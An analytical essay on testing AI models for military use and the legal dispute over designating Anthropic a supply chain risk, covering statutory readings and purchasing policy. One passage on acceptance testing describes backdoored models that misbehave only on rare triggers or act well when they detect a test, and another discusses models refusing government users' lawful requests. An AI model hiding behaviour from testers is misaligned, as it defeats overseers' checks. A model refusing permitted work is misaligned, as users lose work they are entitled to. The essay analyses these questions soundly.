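Acceptance testing is the trial a buyer runs before putting a product into use. Suppose the Department gives a new model 3,000 test requests and it handles them all correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails can pass every test by luck.

The calculation starts with an unknown failure rate, p. The model passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of happening:

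(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large number of tests, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Even a rate of 0.1% could affect many requests in a busy military system. The table shows what different numbers of clean tests would mean for a system that receives 50,000 requests.

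| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures to expect in 50,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Fewer than 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures might be zero. If the model fails one of 3,000 tests, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, or roughly 79 failures in 50,000 requests.

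The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one a hundred times, the 3,000 prompts may provide little more information than the original 30, because a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle most of the others too.

The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose one request in a hundred concerns an incoming attack and the rest are routine office work. A representative set of 3,000 tests will contain about 30 attack requests. If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for attack requests is about 10%. In 50,000 real requests, about 500 would concern an attack, and nearly 50 of those could fail without contradicting the test results. A tester who cares most about attacks should therefore make them a much larger share of the tests than they are of daily traffic. Tests that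 include no attack requests give no statistical assurance about how the model handles them.

Even a large and realistic set of tests gives little protection against behaviour that someone has designed to stay hidden. If a model misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in a million requests, a random set of 3,000 tests has about a 0.3% chance of including that situation. The rule of three would still be correct, because the average failure rate would be tiny, but a single failure is enough for a saboteur who can choose when it happens. The model might also behave well whenever it detects a test, and then more tests of the same kind would not help.

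Research in 2025 and 2026 found that investigators can sometimes uncover behaviour that a model was trained to hide, especially if they can study its internal workings or training data. No method is yet reliable enough to rule such behaviour out.

The Department's testing therefore protects well against the kind of failure the CDC experienced, but much less well against a skilled saboteur. Judge Lin was right that the government had not shown the tests to be inadequate, but the tests the court described would not prove that a future model was free of hidden changes.

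### Which risks depend on the supplier

Two of the technical risks do depend on which company trains the model. The first is that a model may refuse a lawful task that another would perform, because developers train their models towards different principles. The Department can measure this by giving competing models the same tests. The second is that a supplier may stop providing new versions, and suppliers differ in this too. If Anthropic stopped, the Department could keep using an approved model while it moved to another supplier.

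The risk of remote shutdown depends mainly on where the model runs. A service on the developer's own computers can be shut down by a fault, a legal order or a business decision, even if the developer objects to no military use. Anthropic openly objects to two uses, but it cannot switch off a copy of Claude running on the Department's systems.

Any large model could refuse requests unexpectedly or contain hidden changes made in training. The government conceded in California that Claude is not inherently riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin added that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The Department stopped relying on Anthropic by moving its work to other companies' models, but it still has to trust developers whose training it cannot fully check.

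The engineering does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, so any claim that the company poses a specific danger has to rest on the evidence about its intentions.

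## How the two supply chain laws define the risk

The law the Department uses determines whether a supplier's intentions matter. Judge Lin read section 3252 to cover enemies who secretly tamper with military systems, so the Department needed some reason to expect Anthropic to do that. The D.C. Circuit majority read section 4713 to cover anyone who controls what a product will and will not do, whatever their motive.

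### The two definitions, element by element

Congress put the definition now in section 3252 into the defence authorisation act for 2011. When it wrote section 4713 in 2018, it kept the same structure and most of the same words. Both laws define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may do certain things to a product or system, at some stage of its life, to bring about a certain effect.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
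|---|---|---|
| Who may act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" |
| At which stage | From design and manufacture through to operation and maintenance | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement |
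| Done to what | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

Both definitions concern a risk, so officials can act before an attack occurs, but they need grounds for thinking that one of the listed acts may happen.

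The person who may act does not have to be the supplier. A foreign intelligence service could plant code in a loyal company's product without the company's knowledge, and the product would then present a risk under either law. Excluding a supplier therefore does not always mean accusing it, but in this case it did, because Michael's memo described Anthropic itself as the "hostile party".

The laws also differ in what they protect. Section 3252 covers national security systems and the items the Department buys for them, if a loss of integrity in those items could endanger the system. The regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Section 4713 is not limited to national security systems. A model that drafts letters on an ordinary office network would normally fall outside section 3252 but could still be a covered product under section 4713.

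The smaller change in the last row of the table, from "degrade" to "manipulate", also matters. Degrading a system makes it worse, but manipulating a product's function may only make it work differently, so section 4713 can be read to cover changes that do no damage.

### Section 3252 and the hidden enemy

Michael wrote in his memo that by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition" of a supply chain risk under section 3252. He did not say which of the acts listed in that section a contract term would count as.

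Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no connection between the two, writing that the text is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The definition's wording supports her reading. An "adversary" is an opponent, and sabotage, malicious insertion and subversion are all ways of attacking a system, which a supplier does not do by openly telling a buyer what it will not permit.

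Two older documents support this reading. In a 2010 report on the bill, the Senate explained that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Department's networks open to attack through "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects" that suppliers had introduced. In its 2012 instructions for applying the new law, the Department described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

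The 2012 instruction is the stronger evidence of the two, because the Department wrote it soon after the law passed, when it had no dispute with an AI company. But neither document limits the law to foreigners. "Other hostile elements" could include an American saboteur, and a government lawyer could argue that a hidden refusal is one of the "other defects" that worried the Senate. Judge Lin held that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms, even if the Department comes to distrust it as a result. She did not hold that an American company can never be an adversary.

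She also argued from the structure of the law. Congress let the Department use section 3252 without the usual contractor protections, presumably because it expected the targets to be hostile foreign actors. If distrust were enough to make a company an adversary, officials could use this power against any supplier they found "too arrogant or difficult", and the ordinary rules on excluding contractors would protect nobody. Congress also required that an exclusion be "necessary to protect national security", which would mean little if officials could meet that condition by declaring that they no longer trusted a company.

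The government replied that judges owe the Department great deference when it predicts supply chain risks. Judge Lin accepted that deference was due, but wrote that even with "maximum deference", the record gave no articulable basis for suspecting a covert act of sabotage.

An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective, but still concluded that the designation went beyond the statute.

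### How the majority read section 4713

Anthropic argued similarly before the D.C. Circuit that Congress wrote section 4713 to guard against "hostile nation states and other bad actors", and that it was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), quotes that argument and traces the majority's answer through the opinion. CCIA is a trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, and it criticizes the ruling, but it quotes the key passages with page numbers.

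The argument about nationality fails because the law's phrase "any person" includes American companies, even friendly ones. Anthropic's stronger argument was that the listed acts all involve some kind of attack, and the majority used the dictionary to address it.

The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". In that sense, an AI developer manipulates a model whenever it trains it. The majority took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A developer that trains a model not to perform a task has declined to allow that use. Neither definition implies a bad motive or secrecy.

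The position of "maliciously" supports this reading. In the phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function", the word applies only to that act, and no similar word comes before "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate". Congress could have put "maliciously" at the front of the list if it had wanted to require malice for every act.

Under the majority's reading of its words, section 4713 covers the risk that any person may control a product's design to disallow one of its uses. Anthropic fits that description whether or not anyone predicts sabotage, because the company admits, as the D.C. Circuit noted, that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The court added that questions about the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

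According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but the definition of supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not help the company either, because the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and will need new versions.

The majority also said that courts owe more deference where a decision involves "assessments of national security". Judges normally decide for themselves what a statute means and defer, if at all, to an agency's judgment about the facts. But how they read the definition affects how much of the decision they can check. A strict definition gives a court something to check the facts against, whereas if nearly any control over a product meets the definition, the decision rests mostly on the Secretary's opinion that the control is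 dangerous, to which judges defer.

#### Which function did Anthropic deny?

Whether a supplier has denied a function depends on what the product was supposed to do. Suppose a company sells drone navigation software that will not guide a drone near civilian airports, and says so in the manual. One could say the company has denied its customers the use of the software near airports, or that navigating near airports was never a function of the software, so there was nothing to deny.

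If a product is judged against what its supplier promised, only a hidden limit or a later change can count as a denial. Judging it against what the buyer needs makes any limit that gets in the way a denial, even a disclosed one. The majority's phrase "as needed and intended" suggests that it judged Claude against the Department's needs. That standard is natural for a military buyer, but under it, a product could become a supply chain risk when the buyer's plans change, even if the supplier has done nothing new.

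Another problem with this reading is its breadth. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Department's terms, but they also train their models to decline some requests. Under the majority's definitions, they too control a product's design to disallow some of its uses.

The majority could reply that meeting the definition does not automatically exclude a supplier. Congress also required the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, so a developer whose restrictions do not trouble the Department would not be excluded. That reply is fair, but it makes the case depend on the contract rather than the definition. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's remark, made while rejecting the company's free speech claim, that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". If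 Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, there would have been no designation, even if the trained restrictions that met the definition had stayed the same.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson thought the majority had defined "manipulate" as if it stood alone. Courts have long interpreted a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. If a stadium sign forbids "knives, explosives or other dangerous items", nobody takes it to forbid hot coffee, although hot coffee can be dangerous.

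In section 4713, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson inferred from those terms that Congress meant "manipulate" in its more sinister sense, as in manipulating an election. She concluded that the law covers "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". According to CCIA, she also drew on the law's legislative history and called the majority's version a "sterilized definition".

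The Supreme Court read similar wording in a similar way in Fischer v. United States (2024). That case concerned a criminal law that listed ways of tampering with documents and then made it an offence to "otherwise" obstruct an official proceeding. The Court held that the list limited the general words after it. Judge Katsas had argued for a narrow reading of that law when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. Judges have more reason to be cautious with a law that can send people to prison than with one about purchasing, so the decision does not settle the meaning of section 4713. But it shows that "otherwise" does not always extend a law to everything the next verb could mean.

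Her reading also keeps the definition from covering all software engineering. Congress used "manipulate" twice in the definition, once for the act and once for the effect. If the word means "control" in both places, the law covers the risk that any person may control a product's design so as to control its function. Every security update would then qualify, including the ones the Department asks for. And if any control counts, whatever the motive, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malice.

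One item on the list, "extract data," fits the dissent less well. The phrase is neutral, and many makers of ordinary software collect data from it without meaning to deceive anyone. The majority can fairly say that the list is mixed, with two hostile acts and one that may be innocent. Henderson would presumably answer that Congress meant data theft, since it placed the phrase between malicious code and manipulation.

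The deception requirement is the weaker part of her test, because sabotage is usually secret but does not have to be. A supplier that publicly announced it would wreck a system and then did so would subvert it without deceiving anyone. A court could adopt most of her argument but require only an intent to subvert. Anthropic would still fall outside the definition, because openly limiting what one sells is not subversion.

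Henderson objected most forcefully to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under it, she wrote, a contractor presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable. She added that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe that Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

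She therefore concluded that Anthropic does not meet the definition in section 4713 and that the law did not authorise the exclusion. As Reason notes, this meant she did not need to decide the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That would leave her with no reason to dissent on the statute, and it contradicts the passages that Bot Mutiny and CCIA quote from her opinion.

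### What Congress was worried about in 2018

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (before the full court), objects that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the hearings, committee reports and floor statements that accompanied the bill indicated a different kind of threat. He accepts that such material does not decide a case, but argues that it can help judges understand what a law means, and that justices with quite different approaches to interpretation have lately been willing to look beyond the text.

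The events leading up to the 2018 Act support Frazier's view of its purpose. In December 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, fearing that Russian intelligence could exploit them. In August 2018 it restricted purchases of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, for similar reasons. Four months later Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, giving agencies a general power to deal with risky suppliers so that Congress would not have to name each one in a new law.

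Officials feared that a foreign state would use those companies' products to spy or interfere without the buyers noticing. None of the companies had got into trouble for telling the government openly what its products would not do. Henderson had this context in mind when she described the law as one about deception.

The history is limited evidence because Congress often writes a law in broader terms than the events that prompted it, and courts then apply the broader terms. If Congress had been thinking only of Russia and China, it could have written "foreign adversary", but it chose "any person". The most likely reason is that an agency cannot always prove who is behind a suspicious product. The attacker might be a criminal gang or a disgruntled engineer with no link to any government, and "any person" lets the agency act without proving which. This explains why the law covers a broader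 range of attackers, but it gives no reason to think that Congress also meant to broaden the kind of act that counts.

Legislative history is most useful when judges disagree about what a text means, and here three judges split over the meaning of the same list of verbs. Frazier recalls that Justice Elena Kagan likened citing legislative history to putting "extra icing on a cake already frosted", but that comparison suits a case where the text is already clear.

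### Why the two rulings can both stand

The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252. Bot Mutiny reports two reasons: the definition she applied is narrower than the one in section 4713, and Congress let only the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under section 4713, so her decision could not bind it.

The majority could leave Lin's factual findings alone because its reading of section 4713 allows the exclusion even if all of them are correct. Her main finding was that nothing in the record gave a reason to expect covert sabotage, but on the majority's reading the Department does not need to expect it. It is enough that Anthropic controls what Claude will do and uses that control to rule out certain tasks, which the company openly says it does.

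The changes in wording between the two laws also give the majority a respectable argument. When Congress copies an old definition but changes some of the words, courts usually assume it meant to change the law. Here Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", which can describe innocent conduct in a way that "subvert" hardly can.

Still, the two courts disagree more than "no quarrel" suggests. Judge Lin relied on more than the word "adversary." She said the whole text was directed at covert acts, and its two most specific acts, sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, appear in the same words in section 4713. Her reasoning about those acts is close to Henderson's. The majority could accept her result, but it could not have reached its own result by applying her method to section 4713.

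### Five kinds of conduct under each reading

The table shows how the readings differ when applied to the five things a supplier might do when it objects to a use. "Yes" means that a real prospect of the conduct would amount to a supply chain risk. Both laws set further conditions that must be met before exclusion is justified.

| What the supplier does | Section 3252, as Judge Lin read it | Section 4713, as the majority read it | Section 4713, as Judge Henderson read it |
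|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use by contract | No | Yes, if the supplier can also enforce the limit through the product; otherwise unclear | No |
| Trains a model to decline some requests | No, if it discloses them; a hidden block meant to harm the system could count | Yes, disclosed or not | No, if it discloses them; a hidden block meant to subvert the product could count |
| Withdraws service or support openly | No | Unclear, but the dictionary meanings are wide enough | No |
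| Switches off or degrades a system in use | Yes, if it acts covertly to harm the system; doubtful if it acts openly | Yes | Yes, if it acts deceptively; doubtful if it acts openly |
| Alters a model secretly | Yes, if it means to harm the system | Yes | Yes, if it means to subvert the product |

All three readings cover a supplier that secretly alters a model to harm its user. Congress plainly had this case in mind in both laws, and Anthropic has never disputed that such conduct would count. The two courts did not differ on that point, but they did differ over the evidence that Anthropic might do it.

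The definitions differ most on trained refusals. A disclosed refusal does not count as a risk under section 3252 or under Henderson's reading of section 4713, but under the majority's reading of section 4713 it is enough by itself to meet the definition. On that reading, Anthropic met the definition long before the dispute began, including when the Department gave it the July 2025 agreement.

The statute applies less clearly to bans that exist only in a contract. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, and Henderson described the majority's rule as one for contractors who are "willing and able" to enforce their limits. A supplier with a strict licence but no technical means of enforcing it may therefore fall outside the rule. But the dictionary meanings the majority used could cover that supplier too. The statute lists "distribution" as one of the stages,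 and a company that licenses its product only for some purposes is controlling its distribution so as to decline to allow a use. The same logic would cover a supplier that announces it will stop selling. No judge has yet had to decide whether section 4713 goes that far.

The narrow readings also have a gap. If a supplier can reach a system in use and gives a command post an hour's warning before switching it off, the supplier has deceived nobody, so a court that limits the law to covert acts might have to find no supply chain risk. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson could answer that a deliberate shutdown is sabotage even when announced, since "sabotage" appears in both laws without any mention of secrecy. They would then have to emphasize concealment less. Or they could leave the problem to the contract, which can require a long notice period and forbid remote shutdown altogether.

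### Text and consequences

The majority has the strongest textual argument. Congress's earlier definition began with "an adversary", and eight years later Congress wrote "any person" instead. That change rules out any reading of section 4713 that is limited to foreign enemies or to companies hostile to the United States. The petition for rehearing is weakest where it objects that the majority's rule applies "absent any evidence of hostility" (quoted in Bot Mutiny), because hostility is close to what Congress removed.

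But "any person" defines only who can create the risk. On what that person must do, the majority relies on the mildest meaning of "manipulate". Under Henderson's reading, both parts of the definition matter. Anyone can create the risk, including a patriotic company or one of its employees, as long as the feared act resembles sabotage. The majority's reading makes most of the list unnecessary and, taken literally, covers every software update. The dissent has the stronger argument about which acts count, though the phrase "extract data" keeps that argument from being decisive.

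The dissent is much stronger on consequences. Henderson's warning about the next supplier does not depend on unusual facts, since every AI developer shapes what its models will do and any of them may one day disagree with the Department about a use. The petition makes the same point more broadly, saying that the ruling gives this power to the Secretary "(and others)". Civilian agencies can also use Section 4713. Under the majority's reading, the head of a health or transport agency could find that a software company meets the definition because its product won't do something the agency wants.

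Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's complaint as a fear that American businesses will be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the majority's broad reading could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) objected to this breadth on constitutional grounds. It argued that the designation ignored the plain meaning of section 4713 and lacked an "intelligible principle". The phrase comes from a rule that Congress must give the executive some guidance on how to use any power it delegates. Courts rarely strike down a law on that ground, and the further conditions in section 4713 do provide some guidance. The objection is more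 persuasive as a reason to choose the narrower of two possible meanings, because a definition that describes ordinary product design gives officials little help in telling a dangerous supplier from a safe one.

Another argument in the petition, that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's, is unlikely to persuade the full court by itself. The federal rules on rehearing cover conflicts among appeals courts or with the Supreme Court, and Judge Lin sits on a trial court and was applying a different statute. The claim that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" is more promising, because the majority's definition would apply to every company that sells information technology to the government.

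"Manipulate" in section 4713 has two reasonable meanings, and the majority chose the one that puts a supplier that openly states its limits in the same legal category as one that secretly sabotages its product. Defenders of the ruling can say that a court should not rewrite a statute because its results are unwelcome, and that Congress can amend section 4713 if it covers too much. That is right where the words have only one reasonable meaning, but here the court could have chosen the other meaning without rewriting the statute.

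## Whether a military buyer should accept limits on lawful use

Whether the Department should have accepted Anthropic's terms is a question of purchasing policy that no court has had to answer. Accepting them might have been the better choice even if section 4713 lets the Department exclude the company, and the Department might have been right to refuse the same terms from a company that posed no danger.

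Whether a buyer should accept such limits depends largely on what the law allows. Michael argued that law and Department policy already bar both of the uses Anthropic forbids, but he overstated his case on autonomous weapons. The Department's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and senior officials to review some weapons before anyone builds or fields them. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and the Department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

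According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. So the two sides were arguing mostly about future uses and who would decide on them.

### Elected officials and the "private veto"

The Department's case starts with democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress and can hold both accountable for how the country fights. In a 27 February post, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

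Thayer made the same argument more carefully. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit majority also thought that elected officials should weigh the dangers of a new technology, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

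Anthropic can answer that a usage restriction removes one tool without changing who decides. If the company will not sell Claude for launching strikes without human approval, the president can still order a strike and the military can carry it out with another model or with people. Elected officials also control whether the government signs the contract, as it did in July 2025 with both limits in place. Congress could also require every AI supplier to accept all lawful uses, or ban the two restricted uses for everyone.

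That answer works only if the buyer has an alternative. In early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, so a ban on one use could have kept the military from using AI for it at all until another model arrived. The Department can reduce such a limit to an inconvenience by approving more suppliers, so that several competing models are available.

The argument from authority is much stronger against a supplier that wants to rule on particular operations. An officer should not have to wait while a company's employee decides whether a mission fits the terms. Anthropic says it never wanted this role. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, swore that the company had offered a clause denying itself "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making".

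The clause would have helped but would not have settled everything. If the Department lawfully decided to use Claude for something the contract forbade, the clause would seem to support the Department and the ban would support Anthropic. A careful buyer would want to know before signing which provision would prevail.

### Knowing in advance what the tool will do

Commanders build plans around their equipment. Suppose a planner assigns Claude to sort intercepted messages before a raid, then learns two hours beforehand that some of the senders are American and that the task might break the contract. Even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, the planner has to find another tool, ask a lawyer or go ahead and risk a breach. Thayer's organisation argued to the D.C. Circuit that a vendor's power to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology can endanger operations even if the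 vendor never means to sabotage them.

Judge Katsas raised a related worry at the May hearing. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," he said, according to Bloomberg Government. Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

Their worry is about how the model behaves, though, and changing the contract would not make that more predictable. A written ban is one of the few things about a large language model that a planner can look up. The surprises come from trained refusals and ordinary mistakes, and a model can have plenty of both even if its supplier has signed an "all lawful uses" clause.

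The government's own description of AI is also hard to reconcile with its demand. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them. If so, the Department has a strong reason not to let any such model make lethal decisions alone, which is close to what Amodei had been telling it.

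Commanders need to know what a tool will do, so a buyer can fairly insist that suppliers disclose every limit they know of, including those they build in by training. That requirement would rule out hidden limits and last-minute changes, but not a limit the buyer has known about from the start.

### Limits that someone has to interpret

Neither of Anthropic's two phrases is precise enough for an officer to apply in every case. A base security office might use Claude to search public posts for threats against the base. The search would cover thousands of Americans who have threatened nobody, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human command. An AI version might count as "lethal autonomous warfare" only if the incoming craft had a pilot.

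The sides had this kind of trouble before any contract was signed, when they disagreed over missile defence. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it happened again during a real operation, when the sides disagreed about whether the terms barred a use of Claude abroad. It remains unclear what was said then, but whoever was at fault, a crisis is a bad time to interpret a contract.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that "lawful" is vague too. Government lawyers regularly disagree about whether a strike or a search is legal, so an "all lawful uses" clause replaces one difficult interpretation with another. The Department would still gain an important advantage, because its own lawyers would interpret the clause. They are available at any hour, they have the clearances to see the facts, and officers can rely on their answer.

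Vagueness is therefore a good reason to reject badly drafted limits, and a very good reason to reject any that require a phone call in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to reject all limits, because the parties could have drafted them more precisely. They could have listed the defensive systems they meant to allow and specified how many people a search must cover before it counts as mass surveillance.

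### When many suppliers set limits

Limits can also accumulate for the Department in a way they would not for a customer with one supplier, because military products combine parts from many companies. If each company forbids something different, the Department may lawfully use the finished product only in ways that all of them allow.

Suppose ten suppliers contribute to a targeting system, and officers need to check each supplier's terms before 2% of missions. If the need to check one supplier's terms is independent of the need to check another's, officers would have to check at least one supplier's terms before 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of missions, even though each supplier could truthfully say that its own terms rarely matter. Officers might not know which terms apply, because the supplier's contract is often with a prime contractor rather than the Department.

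One reply is that military buyers already deal with complicated licences, export rules and safety limits, and that two restrictions from one company are a smaller burden than ten sets of restrictions. Removing a model from many products is also expensive. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures against Anthropic had forced contractors to "reengineer their government offerings" to keep their contracts.

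The case for uniform terms may be the Department's best argument, because it doesn't require anyone to think badly of Anthropic. A large buyer has good reason to want the same terms from every supplier, and "any lawful use" is an easy standard to apply across hundreds of contracts. A standard with two clearly defined exceptions would also have been uniform, but only if the other AI companies had agreed to the same exceptions.

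### What the developer knows about its model

Anthropic's case for the limit on autonomous warfare is largely technical. Its usage policy is meant to exclude "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Amodei told Michael in January that the company based its proposals on how its models behave, including their "failure modes". Nobody in the California case disputed that large language models can give answers their developers did not intend, or that the danger grows when a model acts with little human supervision.

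A developer knows things that a customer doesn't, because it sees how the model changes during training and learns from failures across many users. The Department, for its part, has the battlefield data, the rules of engagement and the results of its own tests, and it can compare a model's errors with those of tired people working under fire. Anthropic is poorly placed to make that comparison because it cannot see how the Department uses Claude.

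The Department can also object that knowledge of a defect justifies a warning more easily than a ban. An aircraft maker publishes a maximum safe speed, but a pilot with a missile behind him may decide to exceed it. On this view, Anthropic should have explained where Claude fails and let commanders decide whether to take the risk. An enemy may use autonomous weapons whether or not American suppliers approve, and waiting for a better model could also lead to deaths.

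But the pilot mostly risks his own aircraft, whereas a weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle kills people who never agreed to the risk. A company that expects such mistakes has a good reason not to sell its product for that use, even if the buyer disagrees. The buyer does not have to accept the company's judgment as final, though. A limit based on reliability should end when good tests show that the model is reliable enough.

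Amodei made his claim about what "today's technology" can do in January 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable models, including Mythos. The company does not appear to have revised the claim in public, and in June Amodei still spoke of the red lines as in force. Judge Lin's ruling in August describes Anthropic's view of what Claude could do at the time, but gives no error rate and no level of performance at which the company would lift the restriction. Better models do not by themselves prove Anthropic wrong, since a model can get much better at writing software and still be bad at telling a soldier from a farmer. But the claim needs fresh evidence as the technology changes, and the Department can fairly ask for it.

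### Surveillance that the law did not anticipate

Anthropic's argument about surveillance is partly technical too. It warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Its larger concern, as Judge Lin recorded it, was that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules.

American law mostly restricts how the government gets information. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), for example, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But companies also sell location data, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant. An agency might lawfully collect data on people's movements, purchases and public posts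 from separate sources, though no legislator voted to let it combine them into a profile of every citizen.

For a long time, labour costs limited what an agency could do with such records. If an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's profile and works 2,000 hours a year, a million profiles would take 500 analysts a year. A language model running on enough computers could do the work in days. The agency would apply the same legal rules to the same data, but people would lose the protection that came from being too numerous to study.

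This is a serious gap, but it is unclear whether a supplier should fill it. Congress can change the law after public debate, and its rules would bind every agency and vendor. Anthropic's limit binds only its own customers, so an agency that wants to carry out mass surveillance can use another company's model. Anthropic or its owners could also change the limit.

Anthropic can answer that it is not making law when it declines to take part. In his January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is a moral and political position. Improvements in Claude could remove an objection to selling based on reliability, but not this one, since a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. But the Department has less reason to defer to Anthropic here than on reliability, because a company that builds language models has no special expertise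 in how far a democracy should watch its citizens.

If the Department has no plan to use Claude for mass surveillance, accepting a clear ban would hardly have affected its plans and would have reassured people who do not trust official promises. Its reason for refusing would then be concern about precedent, since a supplier that wins two exceptions may ask for a third. Anthropic is less likely to do so because it had been giving up restrictions during the talks, but a buyer also has to consider its other suppliers.

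### How the limits worked in practice

Judge Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions had been "the status quo for two years", during which the company received high clearances and consistent praise. That suggests the military could do useful work under them. But the period was probably shorter than two years. In her March ruling, she dated the first defence use of Claude to November 2024, less than sixteen months before the break, and the Department had been using Claude Gov for less than a year.

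The absence of recorded harm is also less informative than it sounds, because the bans could not have gotten in the Department's way if it never wanted to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes. The D.C. Circuit majority did cite refusals that obstructed government users, but it attributed them to limits built into the model, not to the two contract terms. The history supports only the conclusion that the limits did not noticeably interfere with what the Department was doing in 2025. It cannot show what harm they might have done in a larger war or with more capable models.

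The limits still allowed many uses of Claude, including intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, and help with choosing targets as long as people decided whether to strike.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how much that last permission covers. A US strike hit a school in Minab, killing 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. Maven, the targeting system the military was using, reportedly included Claude. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. He explained that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported.

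Amodei's remarks make it hard to describe Anthropic as trying to run military operations, since it claimed no right to know what had happened, let alone to have stopped it. The remarks also show how little the restriction on autonomous warfare protects civilians when people approve targets quickly. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Several teams working at once would have more time for each target, but a person who must approve a long list may do little more than confirm the software's suggestions. Newsweek also cited reports that blamed the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

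### Other suppliers that set limits

Military buyers have met suppliers' limits before, and their responses have depended heavily on when the limit appeared.

#### Google and Project Maven

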